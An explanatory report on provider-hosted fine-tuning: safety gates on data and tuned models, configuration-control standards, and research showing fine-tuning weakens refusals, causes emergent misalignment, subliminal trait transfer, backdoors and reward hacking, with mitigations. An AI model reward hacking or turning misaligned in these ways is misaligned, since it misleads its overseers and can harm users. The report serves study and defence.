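# Fine-tuning through provider-controlled APIs: safety checks, covert misuse and configuration control

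## How fine-tuning through a provider works

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing AI model on a smaller set of examples or rewards. A business that wants a language model to write in its own style or sort its own documents can fine-tune a general-purpose model instead of building one from scratch. Several large technology companies, called providers in this report, sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer submits training data through a fine-tuning API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another) and can then use the resulting model. The provider holds the model, trains it and runs the result on its own computers. This report calls the model before the customer's training the base model and the resulting model the tuned model.

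Fine-tuning can teach a model a writing style, but it can also weaken the restrictions a provider has built into the model, either by accident or because a customer wants it to. A provider that runs the training itself can set up gates, which are checks that a job or a tuned model must pass before proceeding. How well these gates work depends first on what the provider can see at each stage.

### What fine-tuning changes

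A language model's weights are a very large set of numbers that determine, given some text, how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. Training adjusts the weights, first on an enormous body of text and then on material that makes the model useful as an assistant. This later stage includes safety training, which uses examples and rewards to make the model refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon.

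A model's refusals come from the same weights as the rest of its output, not from a separate list of forbidden topics, so fine-tuning it for one purpose can also change what it refuses. Fine-tuning does not change the filters that a provider runs outside the model on requests and answers.

Prompting also leaves the weights unchanged. A customer who prompts a model puts instructions, and perhaps a few sample answers, into the request itself, and they affect only that request. Google Cloud advises customers to start with prompting and move on to fine-tuning if prompting falls short and they have roughly 100 or more labelled examples. OpenAI's *Model optimization* explains that fine-tuning lets a customer train on more examples than would fit in one request and then send shorter prompts, which reduces cost. For safety, the difference is that fine-tuning produces a new model that nobody has tested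 yet, while a prompted model is still the one the provider tested before release.

### One job from upload to retirement

A clinic might want a model to turn doctors' notes into referral letters in its own format. Its staff would collect 300 pairs of notes and finished letters and remove the patients' details. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, a guide to its Foundry platform, gives enough detail to trace such a job from start to finish.

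The clinic first puts its examples into a text file, one per line. Each example is a short conversation made up of an instruction, the notes and the letter. Microsoft requires at least 10 examples to start a job and suggests beginning with 50 good ones. When the clinic uploads the file, the provider automatically checks its format, encoding and size. This check does not cover safety, but the provider now holds every example in full.

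Next the clinic chooses a base model, a training method and settings. The settings include the number of epochs (complete passes through the data), the batch size (how many examples the model processes before each adjustment) and the learning rate (how large each adjustment is). The clinic can also fix a seed, a number that controls the random choices in training. The same seed and settings should give the same result, though Microsoft warns of rare exceptions. The provider decides which base models are available and sees every choice the clinic makes. OpenAI's record of a finished job lists the dated version of the base model, an identifier for the training file, the settings, the seed, the start and finish times and the name of the tuned model.

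The first safety check takes place before training starts. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written for the GPT-4o generation of models, describes an automatic scan of the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If any of this content exceeds a set severity, the job fails and the clinic gets a message naming the categories. The clinic isn't charged for the failed job and may correct the file and try again, but it cannot adjust the thresholds. Ordinary medical writing could fail the scan, since a psychiatric referral may well have to describe self-harm.

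Training then takes minutes or hours. The clinic watches a few curves, chiefly the loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the letters in the file. If the loss keeps falling on the training letters but rises on letters held back for comparison, the model is memorising instead of learning the format. At the end of each epoch the service saves a checkpoint, a complete working version of the model, and the clinic can deploy any of the last three. The clinic can also pause a job, and Microsoft then runs its safety evaluations before the paused version becomes available. The weights stay on the provider's machines throughout, so the provider could examine every intermediate version, while the clinic sees only the curves and the checkpoints' answers.

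Microsoft's system then runs a second safety check. It holds simulated conversations with the tuned model and measures how often the model gives harmful answers in the same categories as before. If the rate is too high, the clinic cannot deploy the model. According to Microsoft, the evaluation does not store the training data, and the service logs only whether the model is deployable. This helps keep the clinic's letters confidential, but the log does not show how close a model came to failing. What a provider can see, what it examines and what it keeps are separate matters, and a service's documentation may cover only some of them.

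A model that passes must still be deployed, which gives it an address where the clinic's software can send requests. Under Microsoft's permissions, staff with the ordinary user role can train a model, but only an owner can deploy it. An owner can also switch on automatic deployment, which puts the model into service as soon as the job succeeds. The clinic then decides what to ask the model and what to do with the letters it writes. Each request and answer passes through the provider's servers, so the provider can inspect both.

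A few months later, the clinic may train the tuned model further on a hundred new letters. Microsoft calls this continuous fine-tuning. The second job starts from the tuned model instead of the base model, so the result is two fine-tuning jobs removed from any model the provider released.

The clinic can retire a tuned model by deleting the deployment, the model and the uploaded files, but the provider decides how long the model can stay in use. Microsoft removes a deployment after 15 days without use, though the tuned model remains and the clinic can deploy it again. OpenAI shuts down tuned models together with their base models, so every tuned version of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on its platform stops working on 14 January 2027. Microsoft sets separate dates for the end of training and the later end of use. For the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, it announced that training would continue until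 at least the end of September 2026 and deployment until 31 March 2027. After that the clinic has to repeat the job on a newer base model, and the new tuned model has to pass the checks too.

### Measuring how often a gate is right

A safety check can miss harmful jobs or flag harmless ones, so it takes two numbers to describe how well it works. Suppose a provider receives 1,010 fine-tuning jobs in a month, of which 10 are harmful and 1,000 are harmless. Its check flags 8 of the harmful jobs and 20 of the harmless ones. The detection rate is the share of harmful jobs that the check flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless jobs that it flags, here 20 out of 1,000, or 2%.

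At a false positive rate of 2%, 20 of the month's 28 flags fall on customers who did nothing wrong. If only one of the thousand jobs were harmful instead of ten, there would be about 20 false alarms and at most one correct flag. A stricter check would catch more harmful jobs but also stop more legitimate customers, such as clinics. A check that flagged every job would have a detection rate of 100%, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without the false positive rate at the same setting.

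A check's error rate also depends on whether it is measured per example or per file. If a check judges examples one at a time and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, a file of 300 harmless letters has a 99.8% chance of containing at least one flagged letter (1 − 0.98³⁰⁰, assuming the errors are independent). A provider that rejected whole jobs on a single flag would reject nearly every harmless job of that size.

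### Answers, comparisons and graders

The clinic's job was supervised fine-tuning, the most common kind, in which the customer supplies the answers. Training makes the model more likely to produce each letter in the file when given the matching notes. The upload contains everything the customer wants the model to imitate.

In preference-based fine-tuning, the customer supplies examples that each contain a prompt and two responses, one marked as better. Training makes the preferred response more probable and the other less probable, according to Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*. This suits qualities such as tone, which people recognise more easily than they can define. Google recommends a round or two of supervised training on the preferred responses first. Microsoft and OpenAI offer a version called direct preference optimisation. Checking the data is slightly harder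 with this method because the check has to cover the labels as well as the text. A curt or offensive response marked as rejected is there so that training will push the model away from it.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a grader, a procedure that scores any answer. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes a loop in which the model writes answers to the prompts, the grader scores them, and the service adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. On Google's service, scores run from −1 to 1, and a few dozen prompts can be enough. The clinic might write a short program that awards points for each required heading and deducts them if the letter is longer than a page. Google Cloud also accepts graders that compare the answer with a reference answer, use another AI model with a marking guide, or run on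 a web service the customer has built. A customer can combine up to 16 graders with different weights. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, also lets customers choose between custom code and a judging model, according to its *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*.

This third method is the hardest for the provider to check because the model writes the answers that shape it only after training begins. A scan before training can cover the prompts and perhaps the grader, but even an honest customer may not foresee what the grader will end up rewarding. The clinic's program, for example, could teach a model to print all the right headings above empty paragraphs. This is reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores in a way that the grader's author did not intend. Microsoft now shows customers the intermediate answers and their grades at each checkpoint so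 that they can catch reward hacking early. The provider has these answers before the customer does, so it could also check them during training.

### Adapters

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model, which is expensive and would require the provider to store and run a separate full-sized model for each customer. Most hosted services therefore keep the base model's weights fixed and train a small set of added weights, called an adapter. The usual technique is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Microsoft uses for its fine-tuning and Google uses for its reinforcement fine-tuning.

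A model's weights are stored in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the tuned model calculates with W + BA. Training changes only B and A, which form the adapter. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. The width of B, 8 here, is called the rank. A customer tuning a Gemini model can choose the adapter's size, and Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* notes that a larger adapter can learn more complex tasks but needs more data and more time.

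Because the base model stays fixed, all the changes from a customer's job are in one small file, the adapter. The provider can run the same question with and without the adapter and compare the answers, or remove the adapter to restore the original model. Although the file is small, the provider cannot tell by inspecting its numbers whether they encode a letter format or something worse. Those numbers are applied to every request the tuned model receives, whatever the subject.

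### Downloadable weights

All of these checks depend on the provider keeping the weights. Microsoft states that on its pay-per-use service for models from other publishers, a tuned model is for the customer's exclusive use, and the customer can delete it but not download it. Some developers instead publish their weights, as Google does with its Gemma models. Anyone can then download a copy and fine-tune it on their own hardware. The developer doesn't see the data or the result and cannot recall the model later.

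Cloud companies also fine-tune such open models as a service. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* lists several sizes of Gemma 4 among the supported models. Safety checks on these jobs can still protect honest customers from a bad result, but they do little to stop someone determined to misuse the model, who can fine-tune the same base model elsewhere.

### Services in late 2026

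Customers can't fine-tune most of the newest flagship models. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, supervised tuning became generally available for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Flash-Lite in October 2026 and for Gemini 3.8 Flash in November. The notes announce no tuning for the Gemini 4 models released in the same weeks. In May 2026, Microsoft offered fine-tuning for OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini families, a few open models and, for selected customers only, GPT-5. OpenAI is winding down its own fine-tuning service. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed Amazon's Nova models, Meta's Llama 3 models and one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024. Amazon also sells access to far newer Claude models, up to the 5.5 generation in AWS's *Models at a glance*, but customers can only prompt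 them.

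## What configuration control requires

Engineers who maintain railway signals or chemical plants face much the same problem as a provider with a newly tuned model, because someone has changed a system that had already passed its tests. The engineers handle this with configuration control, which means evaluating, approving, verifying and recording every change to a baseline. A baseline is an approved, uniquely identified version of the system against which engineers judge later changes.

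A test result describes the version that was tested. After a change, engineers have to work out which results still hold. Configuration control lets them do this without repeating every test after every change.

### The standards in force

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) treats change control as one part of configuration management. Its general guidelines, *Quality management* (2017), numbered ISO 10007, cover products and services of any kind, from concept to disposal. The 2017 edition is current, and ISO has a working draft of its replacement. IEEE (2012), a standard from the engineers' professional body, sets minimum requirements for configuration management in systems and software, but it has been inactive since March 2023 and a revision is under way.

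The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy measures, called controls, for information systems. NIST (2025) issued release 5.2.0 that August. FedRAMP, the US government programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies, reproduces the 56 controls and enhancements in the configuration management family in *Configuration Management*. The central control is CM-3, which covers change control. FedRAMP includes CM-4, on impact analysis, at all three of its requirement levels but CM-3 only at the upper two.

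The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61508, a standard for safety-critical control systems whose third part covers software. The 2010 edition is still in force. Voting on the next edition closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association, an industry group, expects it in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The association's checklist for assessing software against the 2010 edition includes items on configuration management, which apply at every safety level (The 61508 Association, 2023).

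### A changed limit, step by step

Suppose a factory heats cleaning fluid in three identical tanks. Each tank has a controller that switches the heater off when the fluid reaches 80 °C. This limit is a number in a parameter file, which the controller's program reads when it starts. The factory is moving to a new fluid that works best at a higher temperature, so the production manager wants to raise the limit to 85 °C. The program will not change.

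The work begins before the request with identification, in which the engineers decide which items to control and record an approved version of each. ISO (2017) defines a baseline as approved information that fixes a product's characteristics at a point in time and serves as the reference from then on. Here the baseline includes version 4.2 of the program and revision 17 of the parameter file. The 61508 Association's checklist also requires the developer to control the safety analyses, requirements, design documents, test plans and results, and the tools that build and test the software. Tools matter because a compiler translates source code into a running program, and a different compiler could produce a different program from the same source. The developer must also be able to rebuild earlier baselines.

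The production manager then files a change request stating the parameter, its old and new values and the reason. Every later record of the change will cite the request's number, 58.

Before anyone decides on a change, an engineer carries out a change impact analysis to work out what else the change could affect and what the factory must test again. IEC's definition includes effects on other functions and components in the same system and on other systems. In *Change Impact Analysis as required by safety standards, what to do?*, Myklebust, Stålhane and colleagues found that IEC 61508 and several other standards require this analysis without explaining how to do it. They also report that inadequate analyses have delayed products by months and even years.

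Their own procedure starts from traceability, meaning recorded links from each requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it. The engineer follows the links from the changed item to find the code, documentation, tests and earlier safety analyses that may need attention. In the factory, the links from the temperature limit lead to three requirements:

| Requirement | Code that carries it out | Number of tests |
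|---|---|---|
| Switch the heater off at the limit | Cut-off module | 4 |
| Sound an alarm at least 5 °C below the limit | Alarm module | 3 |
| Refuse any limit outside 60–86 °C | File loader | 2 |

The full suite has 240 tests, but the engineer can use the links to narrow the rerun to nine. The other 231 exercise code that never reads the limit, and since the program is the same, their old results are still valid. Without traceability, the engineer would have to run all 240 or guess which ones mattered. Myklebust and colleagues warn that impact analysis without traceability and the relevant documents is "extremely difficult and costly".

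The new value passes the range check. The checklist requires such ranges for configuration data, along with the authorised combinations of values, such as the gap between the alarm and the limit. But the links also lead to an old hazard analysis, which reveals a problem that the nine tests would miss. The tank's lining is safe up to 90 °C, and the fluid warms by up to 4 °C after the heater switches off. At the old limit the fluid could reach 84 °C, but at the new limit it could reach 89 °C, which leaves a margin of only 1 °C. The 4 °C figure also comes from measurements with the old fluid, and the new fluid may warm faster, so the engineer adds a measurement with the new fluid to the list.

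Someone with the authority to refuse the change must then decide whether to approve it. Under CM-3, an organisation approves or rejects each proposed change "with explicit consideration for security and privacy impact analyses" and documents the decision. At the factory, the safety manager approves request 58 on condition that the new fluid stays below 90 °C.

Myklebust and colleagues note that IEC 61508 and the railway standard EN 50128 require engineers to return to an appropriate phase of development for every change. A limit of 88 °C would have fallen outside the permitted range, so the engineers would have had to revisit the requirement, then the design and tests that follow from it.

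To verify the change, an engineer runs the nine tests and the extra measurement on a spare tank, where the fluid peaks at 88 °C. An enhancement to CM-3 requires this testing before the organisation finalises a change. Installation needs a separate check because a file can arrive damaged or the controller can keep using the old one. The 61508 Association's checklist therefore has the developer confirm that the new data is intact and has completely replaced the earlier version. After installation, the engineer tests the cut-off once more on the working tank. SP 800-53 has a matching step, which is to verify after a change that the affected controls still work as intended.

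The factory also records the progress of the change. ISO calls this status accounting, and it covers the approved configuration, the state of proposed changes and the progress of approved ones. After a week, the record shows revision 18 on tanks 1 and 2 and revision 17 on tank 3, which is due for the change at its next cleaning. Until then, an operator would be wrong to assume that all three tanks have the same limit. The factory keeps revision 17 in case it has to reverse the change.

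Some months later, an auditor compares the record with the controllers. If tank 2 has a limit of 83 °C and the record contains no request for it, someone has bypassed the process. The value is within the permitted range and may well be harmless, but nobody has assessed it.

### Access control, version control and testing

Organisations often have only part of this process in place, such as access control, which determines who can make a change. SP 800-53 covers access control separately, in CM-5, and offers an optional enhancement that requires two people to authorise certain changes. In the factory, access control would stop a visitor from editing the parameter file, but an authorised engineer could still enter a value that damages the lining.

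Version control keeps successive versions of a file, usually with the name of the person who made each change, and lets engineers restore an old one. The checklist expects developers to use configuration management software, and version control is a large part of what that software does. But a version history can be complete and accurate even if nobody asked whether a revision was safe to install.

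Quality testing is evidence of how a version behaves in the tests someone chose to run. All 240 of the factory's tests could have passed while the lining was at risk, because none used the new fluid. A pass on the spare tank also doesn't show which file is running on tank 3.

### What the method takes for granted

Cutting 240 tests to nine is safe only under certain conditions, which the factory easily meets. Its engineers can describe the change exactly: one number goes from 80 to 85. They can also identify which parts of the software it could affect, because only three modules read that number, which a code search can confirm. Their specification also defines the correct result for each test. The checklist requires the software validation plan to set out the input signals, expected outputs and criteria for passing.

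Working out everything a change affects is often the hardest of these, even in conventional engineering. Suppose a fourth module used the limit to decide when to start a cooling pump, and nobody had recorded the link. The analysis would leave out the pump's tests, and the factory would install the new limit without running them. Regression testing, which means rerunning old tests to check that a change hasn't broken anything, gives some protection against unrecorded links. The next edition of IEC 61508's software part adds requirements for it. Some effects also cross specialisms. Myklebust and colleagues point out that software can affect a device's electromagnetic compatibility, its ability to work near other equipment without either disturbing the other. This is one reason they want people with different expertise to take part in the analysis.

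Configuration control is harder when data does more than set a value. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the coming edition, has separate guidance for systems with fixed, limited and open functionality. The factory's controller is a simple case because no entry in its parameter file can give it a new function. A fine-tuning job fits the method less well because the new weights affect every request and a general-purpose model has no complete specification to test against.

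The review also relied on an honest request. The production manager gave the real reason for the change, and the mention of a new fluid led the engineer to take the extra measurement. Someone who wanted to damage the tanks could have left out the fluid. Outside the analysis of hazards and risks, the coming edition of IEC 61508 sets no requirements of its own for malicious action and refers readers to separate security standards. In SP 800-53, one enhancement to CM-4 requires an organisation to analyse changes in a separate test environment and to look for "intentional malice" as well as flaws and incompatibility. FedRAMP requires this enhancement only at its most demanding level.

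### NIST's overlays for AI systems

NIST has begun to adapt SP 800-53, its catalogue of controls, to AI through overlays. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay tailors controls from the catalogue to a particular technology or setting. The project covers five use cases, including generative models (such as language-model assistants), predictive systems, and the security of AI developers.

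The most detailed text so far is *Using and Fine-Tuning Predictive AI*, a discussion draft that NIST (2026) prepared for a workshop in January. Predictive AI here means models that forecast outcomes from past data. The draft's two cases are a system that predicts equipment failures from sensor readings and one that screens job applicants. In both, the organisation updates the model as real outcomes come in, and may run it on its own machines or in another company's cloud.

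The draft proposes widening the CM-2 baseline to include the AI software, the settings for data and training pipelines, and the model's configuration files. Its entry for CM-4 states that "minor configuration changes could significantly alter model behavior" and extends impact analysis to that behaviour, but the draft doesn't explain how to predict the effect before making a change. Both entries add guidance without changing the wording of the underlying requirement. CM-3 appears only in a list of further controls that NIST proposes to include, so the draft has no tailored guidance on approving a change to a model.

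Two other entries more closely resemble the checks on a fine-tuning service. One recommends scanning for vulnerabilities after significant changes to a model or its pipeline. Under the other, an organisation would not be expected to deploy a model that falls short of the organisation's own quality measures.

The planned volume on adapting and using generative AI is the most relevant to customers who fine-tune language models through a provider, while the volume for AI developers may matter more to the providers. NIST intended to release public drafts of the introductory and predictive volumes by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June) and to finish the series in 2027. In October 2026 it renamed the project after an executive order required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". After the change, the January outline was still available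 for download on the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, and no public draft of any volume had been announced there.

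## Why harmless training data can still make a model less safe

A provider can't reliably predict how fine-tuning will change a model by reading the training examples. Researchers have found that ordinary instruction data can weaken a model's refusals, that training on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects, and that lists of numbers generated by one model can pass its preference for owls to another. These are side effects or findings from research on how models generalise. The next section covers customers who deliberately disguise harmful data and the classifiers meant to catch them.

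### What the training objective leaves out

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write supervised fine-tuning as a search for the change Δθ to the weights θ that minimises the loss

L(Δθ) = −Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

In example i, sᵢ is the standing instruction, uᵢ is the user's message and aᵢ is the answer the customer wants. The loss falls as the model assigns higher probability to those answers. The sum for the clinic's job has 300 terms, one per letter.

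None of the 300 terms in the loss concerns a request for help with fraud. Suppose two changes to the weights make the letters equally probable, but one also halves the rate at which the model refuses such requests. The loss is the same for both, so minimising it gives no preference for the change that keeps the refusals. Much of the model's earlier behaviour usually survives anyway, because training starts from the safety-trained weights and moves them only a little.

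The effect of a training example also depends on the model's current weights, the other examples in the file and settings such as the learning rate. Someone who reads the examples one at a time learns little about any of these.

### Ordinary datasets and weaker refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on harmless data could accidentally make a model less safe. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of everyday instructions and answers. They also fine-tuned the Llama model on LLaVA-Instruct, which teaches a model to discuss images. They made one pass through the data in each case and used the officially recommended settings for Llama.

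Before and after training, they gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The table gives the share of answers that scored 5.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
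| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

After training on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo fully complied with about 105 of the 330 harmful requests, up from about 18. The training had weakened the model's restrictions but not removed them. The effect varied by type of request, and malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the most affected. A test that covered only a few types could therefore have missed much of the change.

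The training settings also mattered. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened Llama's safety more, though extra passes through the data did not always do so. Two customers could therefore upload the same file and get models with different refusal rates.

Qi and colleagues suggest two possible causes, which their experiments don't separate. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses earlier skills as it learns new ones. The other is a tension between helpfulness and caution. Training on thousands of examples in which the assistant does as asked may make it more inclined to do as asked in general.

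They also fine-tuned both models on openly harmful data, which removed most of the refusals. OpenAI's data moderation at the time did not stop the job.

The percentages were measured on models that providers have since replaced, so they can't be applied to current services. The experiment still showed that a customer can accidentally make a model refuse fewer harmful requests by fine-tuning it on data that no reasonable reviewer would reject.

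### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can affect more than refusals. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaved badly on subjects the training didn't cover, which they called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming requests answered with insecure code that the users had not asked for and were not warned about. When the researchers then asked open-ended questions unrelated to programming, the model sometimes praised Nazis, stated falsehoods or gave dangerous medical advice.

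This data was harmful, since code with security holes can hurt the people who run it. But the harm was narrow and easy to overlook, and nothing in the file resembled the answers the model later gave.

The measured rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the best-known rate, 20%, comes from eight questions that the original researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, which is the better estimate of how the model behaves on questions that weren't selected for their answers.

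Betley and colleagues included two controls. In one, the model learned from secure code written for the same requests. In the other, the answers contained the same insecure code as the original training data, but the users had asked for it for a legitimate educational purpose. Neither control produced broad misalignment on the standard questions. The educational control is more informative because it changed only the users' requests. According to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), models trained on it still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original data. Betley and colleagues proposed that a helpful assistant might plausibly write flawed code for a class, but that giving it to an unsuspecting user implies bad intentions. Training on the original data, they suggested, had made the model more like an assistant with such intentions.

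Dubiński and colleagues repeated this control with GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when they reworded the questions to resemble the educational requests in the training data, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% in GPT-4o. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero on the same reworded questions. The stated educational purpose therefore limited the spread of misalignment, but in at least one model, some misalignment remained that the standard questions did not reveal.

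Emergent misalignment is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein trained separate versions of GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure and secure code, and counted a model as affected only if the insecure-code version was significantly worse than the secure-code version. GPT-4o was affected, as were two open models in both of their training runs and three more in one of two runs. The two open models affected in both runs were among the largest, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters (weights).

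Small models can also become misaligned on general questions, depending on the training data. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. It gave misaligned answers to only 4% of general questions after training on insecure code, but to between 20% and 26% after training on subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. A provider could not rule out the effect from a model's size alone, or from results on one kind of training data.

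A training example's effect can also depend on the other examples in the file. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean examples to poisoned ones that had little effect on their own could create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt has a particular feature.

### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, passes on a trait through training examples that have no visible connection to it. Insecure code, by contrast, has flaws that a reviewer with time and expertise could find.

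*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure for testing subliminal learning. Researchers give a teacher model a trait, such as a love of a particular animal. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests, then ask the student about the trait. In the best-known case, the student came to prefer owls after being fine-tuned on number sequences from a teacher that preferred owls.

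The transfer worked when teacher and student came from the same base model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that in the original experiment the owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

A short calculation shows why a teacher's trait passes more easily to a student that starts from the same weights. Let the base model have weights θ and the teacher θ + d, where d is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. For a small d, the teacher's outputs on any set of prompts differ from the base model's by about Jd, where the matrix J records how much each output changes when each weight changes. Suppose a student starts from θ and takes one small training step towards the teacher's outputs, with squared error as the loss. Its weights change by a positive multiple of JᵀJd. The inner product of that step with d is a positive multiple of dᵀJᵀJd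 = ‖Jd‖², which is never negative. The step therefore cannot move the student away from the teacher's change, and it will usually move the student towards it. This holds whatever the prompts are about, so they need not have anything to do with the trait. The guarantee no longer holds if the student starts from different weights, because its J is then different.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a bias in the teacher model shifts the numbers it generates in ways that depend on its internal structure, and that only a student with the same structure can learn the bias from those numbers.

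*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, October 2026) indicates that a shared base model makes transfer much stronger but isn't necessary. The experiment used small models that differed in known ways, such as initial weights or the order of training data. It compared students trained on numbers from a teacher biased toward an animal with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. When teacher and student were the same 160-million-parameter model, 97% of students developed a stronger preference for the animal than any control. Among those students, the median rise in the probability of naming the animal was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both initial weights and data order, 19% of students beat every control, with a median rise among them of 0.8 points. But a few of these mismatched pairs showed large effects, and some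 transfer occurred even between models with different architectures.

A customer of a fine-tuning service could easily meet the stronger condition. The clinic might use its tuned model to write several hundred practice letters, then train a fresh copy of the same base model on them. If the first model had become less cautious, the second might too, even if every letter was good. The experiments with numbers and owls do not establish how often this happens with ordinary business text. Still, to assess the risk, a provider would need to know which model, if any, wrote the training data, and it may not be able to tell from the text.

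### Constraining the training

If a provider can't tell from the data how training will affect a model's safety, it can change the training instead. It runs every job, so it can add examples, alter the objective or stop early without asking the customer to do anything.

The simplest of these is to mix safety examples, which are harmful requests paired with refusals, into the customer's file. This adds terms to the loss that rise when the model stops refusing. Qi and colleagues tried this when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset. The model fully complied with 31.8% of harmful requests without safety examples, 21.8% with 250, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000. The rate before fine-tuning was 5.5%, so even the best result reversed less than half of the increase. Qi and colleagues expected the recovery to be incomplete because the original safety training had used human feedback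 as well as sample answers.

A second approach is to penalise drift, meaning departure from the base model's behaviour. The service then minimises

total loss = task loss + λ × drift

where drift measures how far the tuned model's answers to a set of safety prompts depart from the base model's, and λ is a weight that the provider chooses. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities and is zero when they are identical.

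Suppose the base model refuses a certain request with probability 0.95. If the tuned model refuses it with probability 0.94, the divergence is about 0.001. If the tuned model's probability falls to 0.70, the divergence is 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.70) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.30), or about 0.20. Suppose the change that caused this fall also reduced the task loss by 0.05. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.02 and the total loss goes down, so training moves toward the change. With λ at 1, the penalty is 0.20 and the total loss goes up, so training moves away from it. A higher λ protects refusals better, but it also blocks more changes that would help the customer.

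The provider can also stop training sooner. Schreiber and Goldstein examined saved checkpoints of their affected open models and found that the models learned most of the target skill before becoming misaligned. In five of seven affected runs, a checkpoint with at least 90% of the skill showed no significant misalignment. In the other two, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment had 75% and 87% of the skill. The service already saves checkpoints, so this method needs no new training technique, but it does need a test that can detect the misalignment at each checkpoint.

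### The cost to the customer's task

Kaczér and colleagues compared several of these methods from the point of view of a provider that sells fine-tuning. Their drift penalty differs from the version above only in measuring departure from the base model on the customer's own training data instead of on safety prompts. They also added a different kind of example, ordinary good answers to harmless questions, because they wanted to stop emergent misalignment. They added these at 5% of the size of the customer's data.

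They chose these examples either at random or by score. The scoring favoured examples whose answers were much less probable under several deliberately misaligned models than under the aligned one, because training on good answers that a misaligned model would seldom give counters misalignment most. They also filtered out refusals, which had tended to make the tuned model answer general questions incoherently.

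They measured the downside using harmless tasks that the base model could not do, such as arithmetic with redefined symbols, where a plus sign might mean another operation, and answering questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. The second column gives the share of misaligned answers to general questions after training on harmful medical advice.

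| Training method | Misaligned answers | Accuracy, redefined arithmetic | Accuracy, Faroese |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 19.8% | 30.0% | 41.6% |
| Drift penalty | 1.6% | 0.0% | 44.6% |
| Random good examples | 4.4% | 28.5% | 40.9% |
| Selected good examples | 1.5% | 36.1% | 40.3% |

Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a few points may be chance. The zero is too large a difference to dismiss, and the model also failed to learn two harder versions of the arithmetic under the penalty. A model has to depart from the base model to learn a new meaning for the plus sign, and this penalty applies on the prompts where it must do so. The penalty did not affect Faroese, perhaps because the new answers did not contradict anything the base model already did. A provider that applied this penalty to every job would serve many customers well but leave others with a model that had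 learned nothing, and it might not know in advance which customers those would be.

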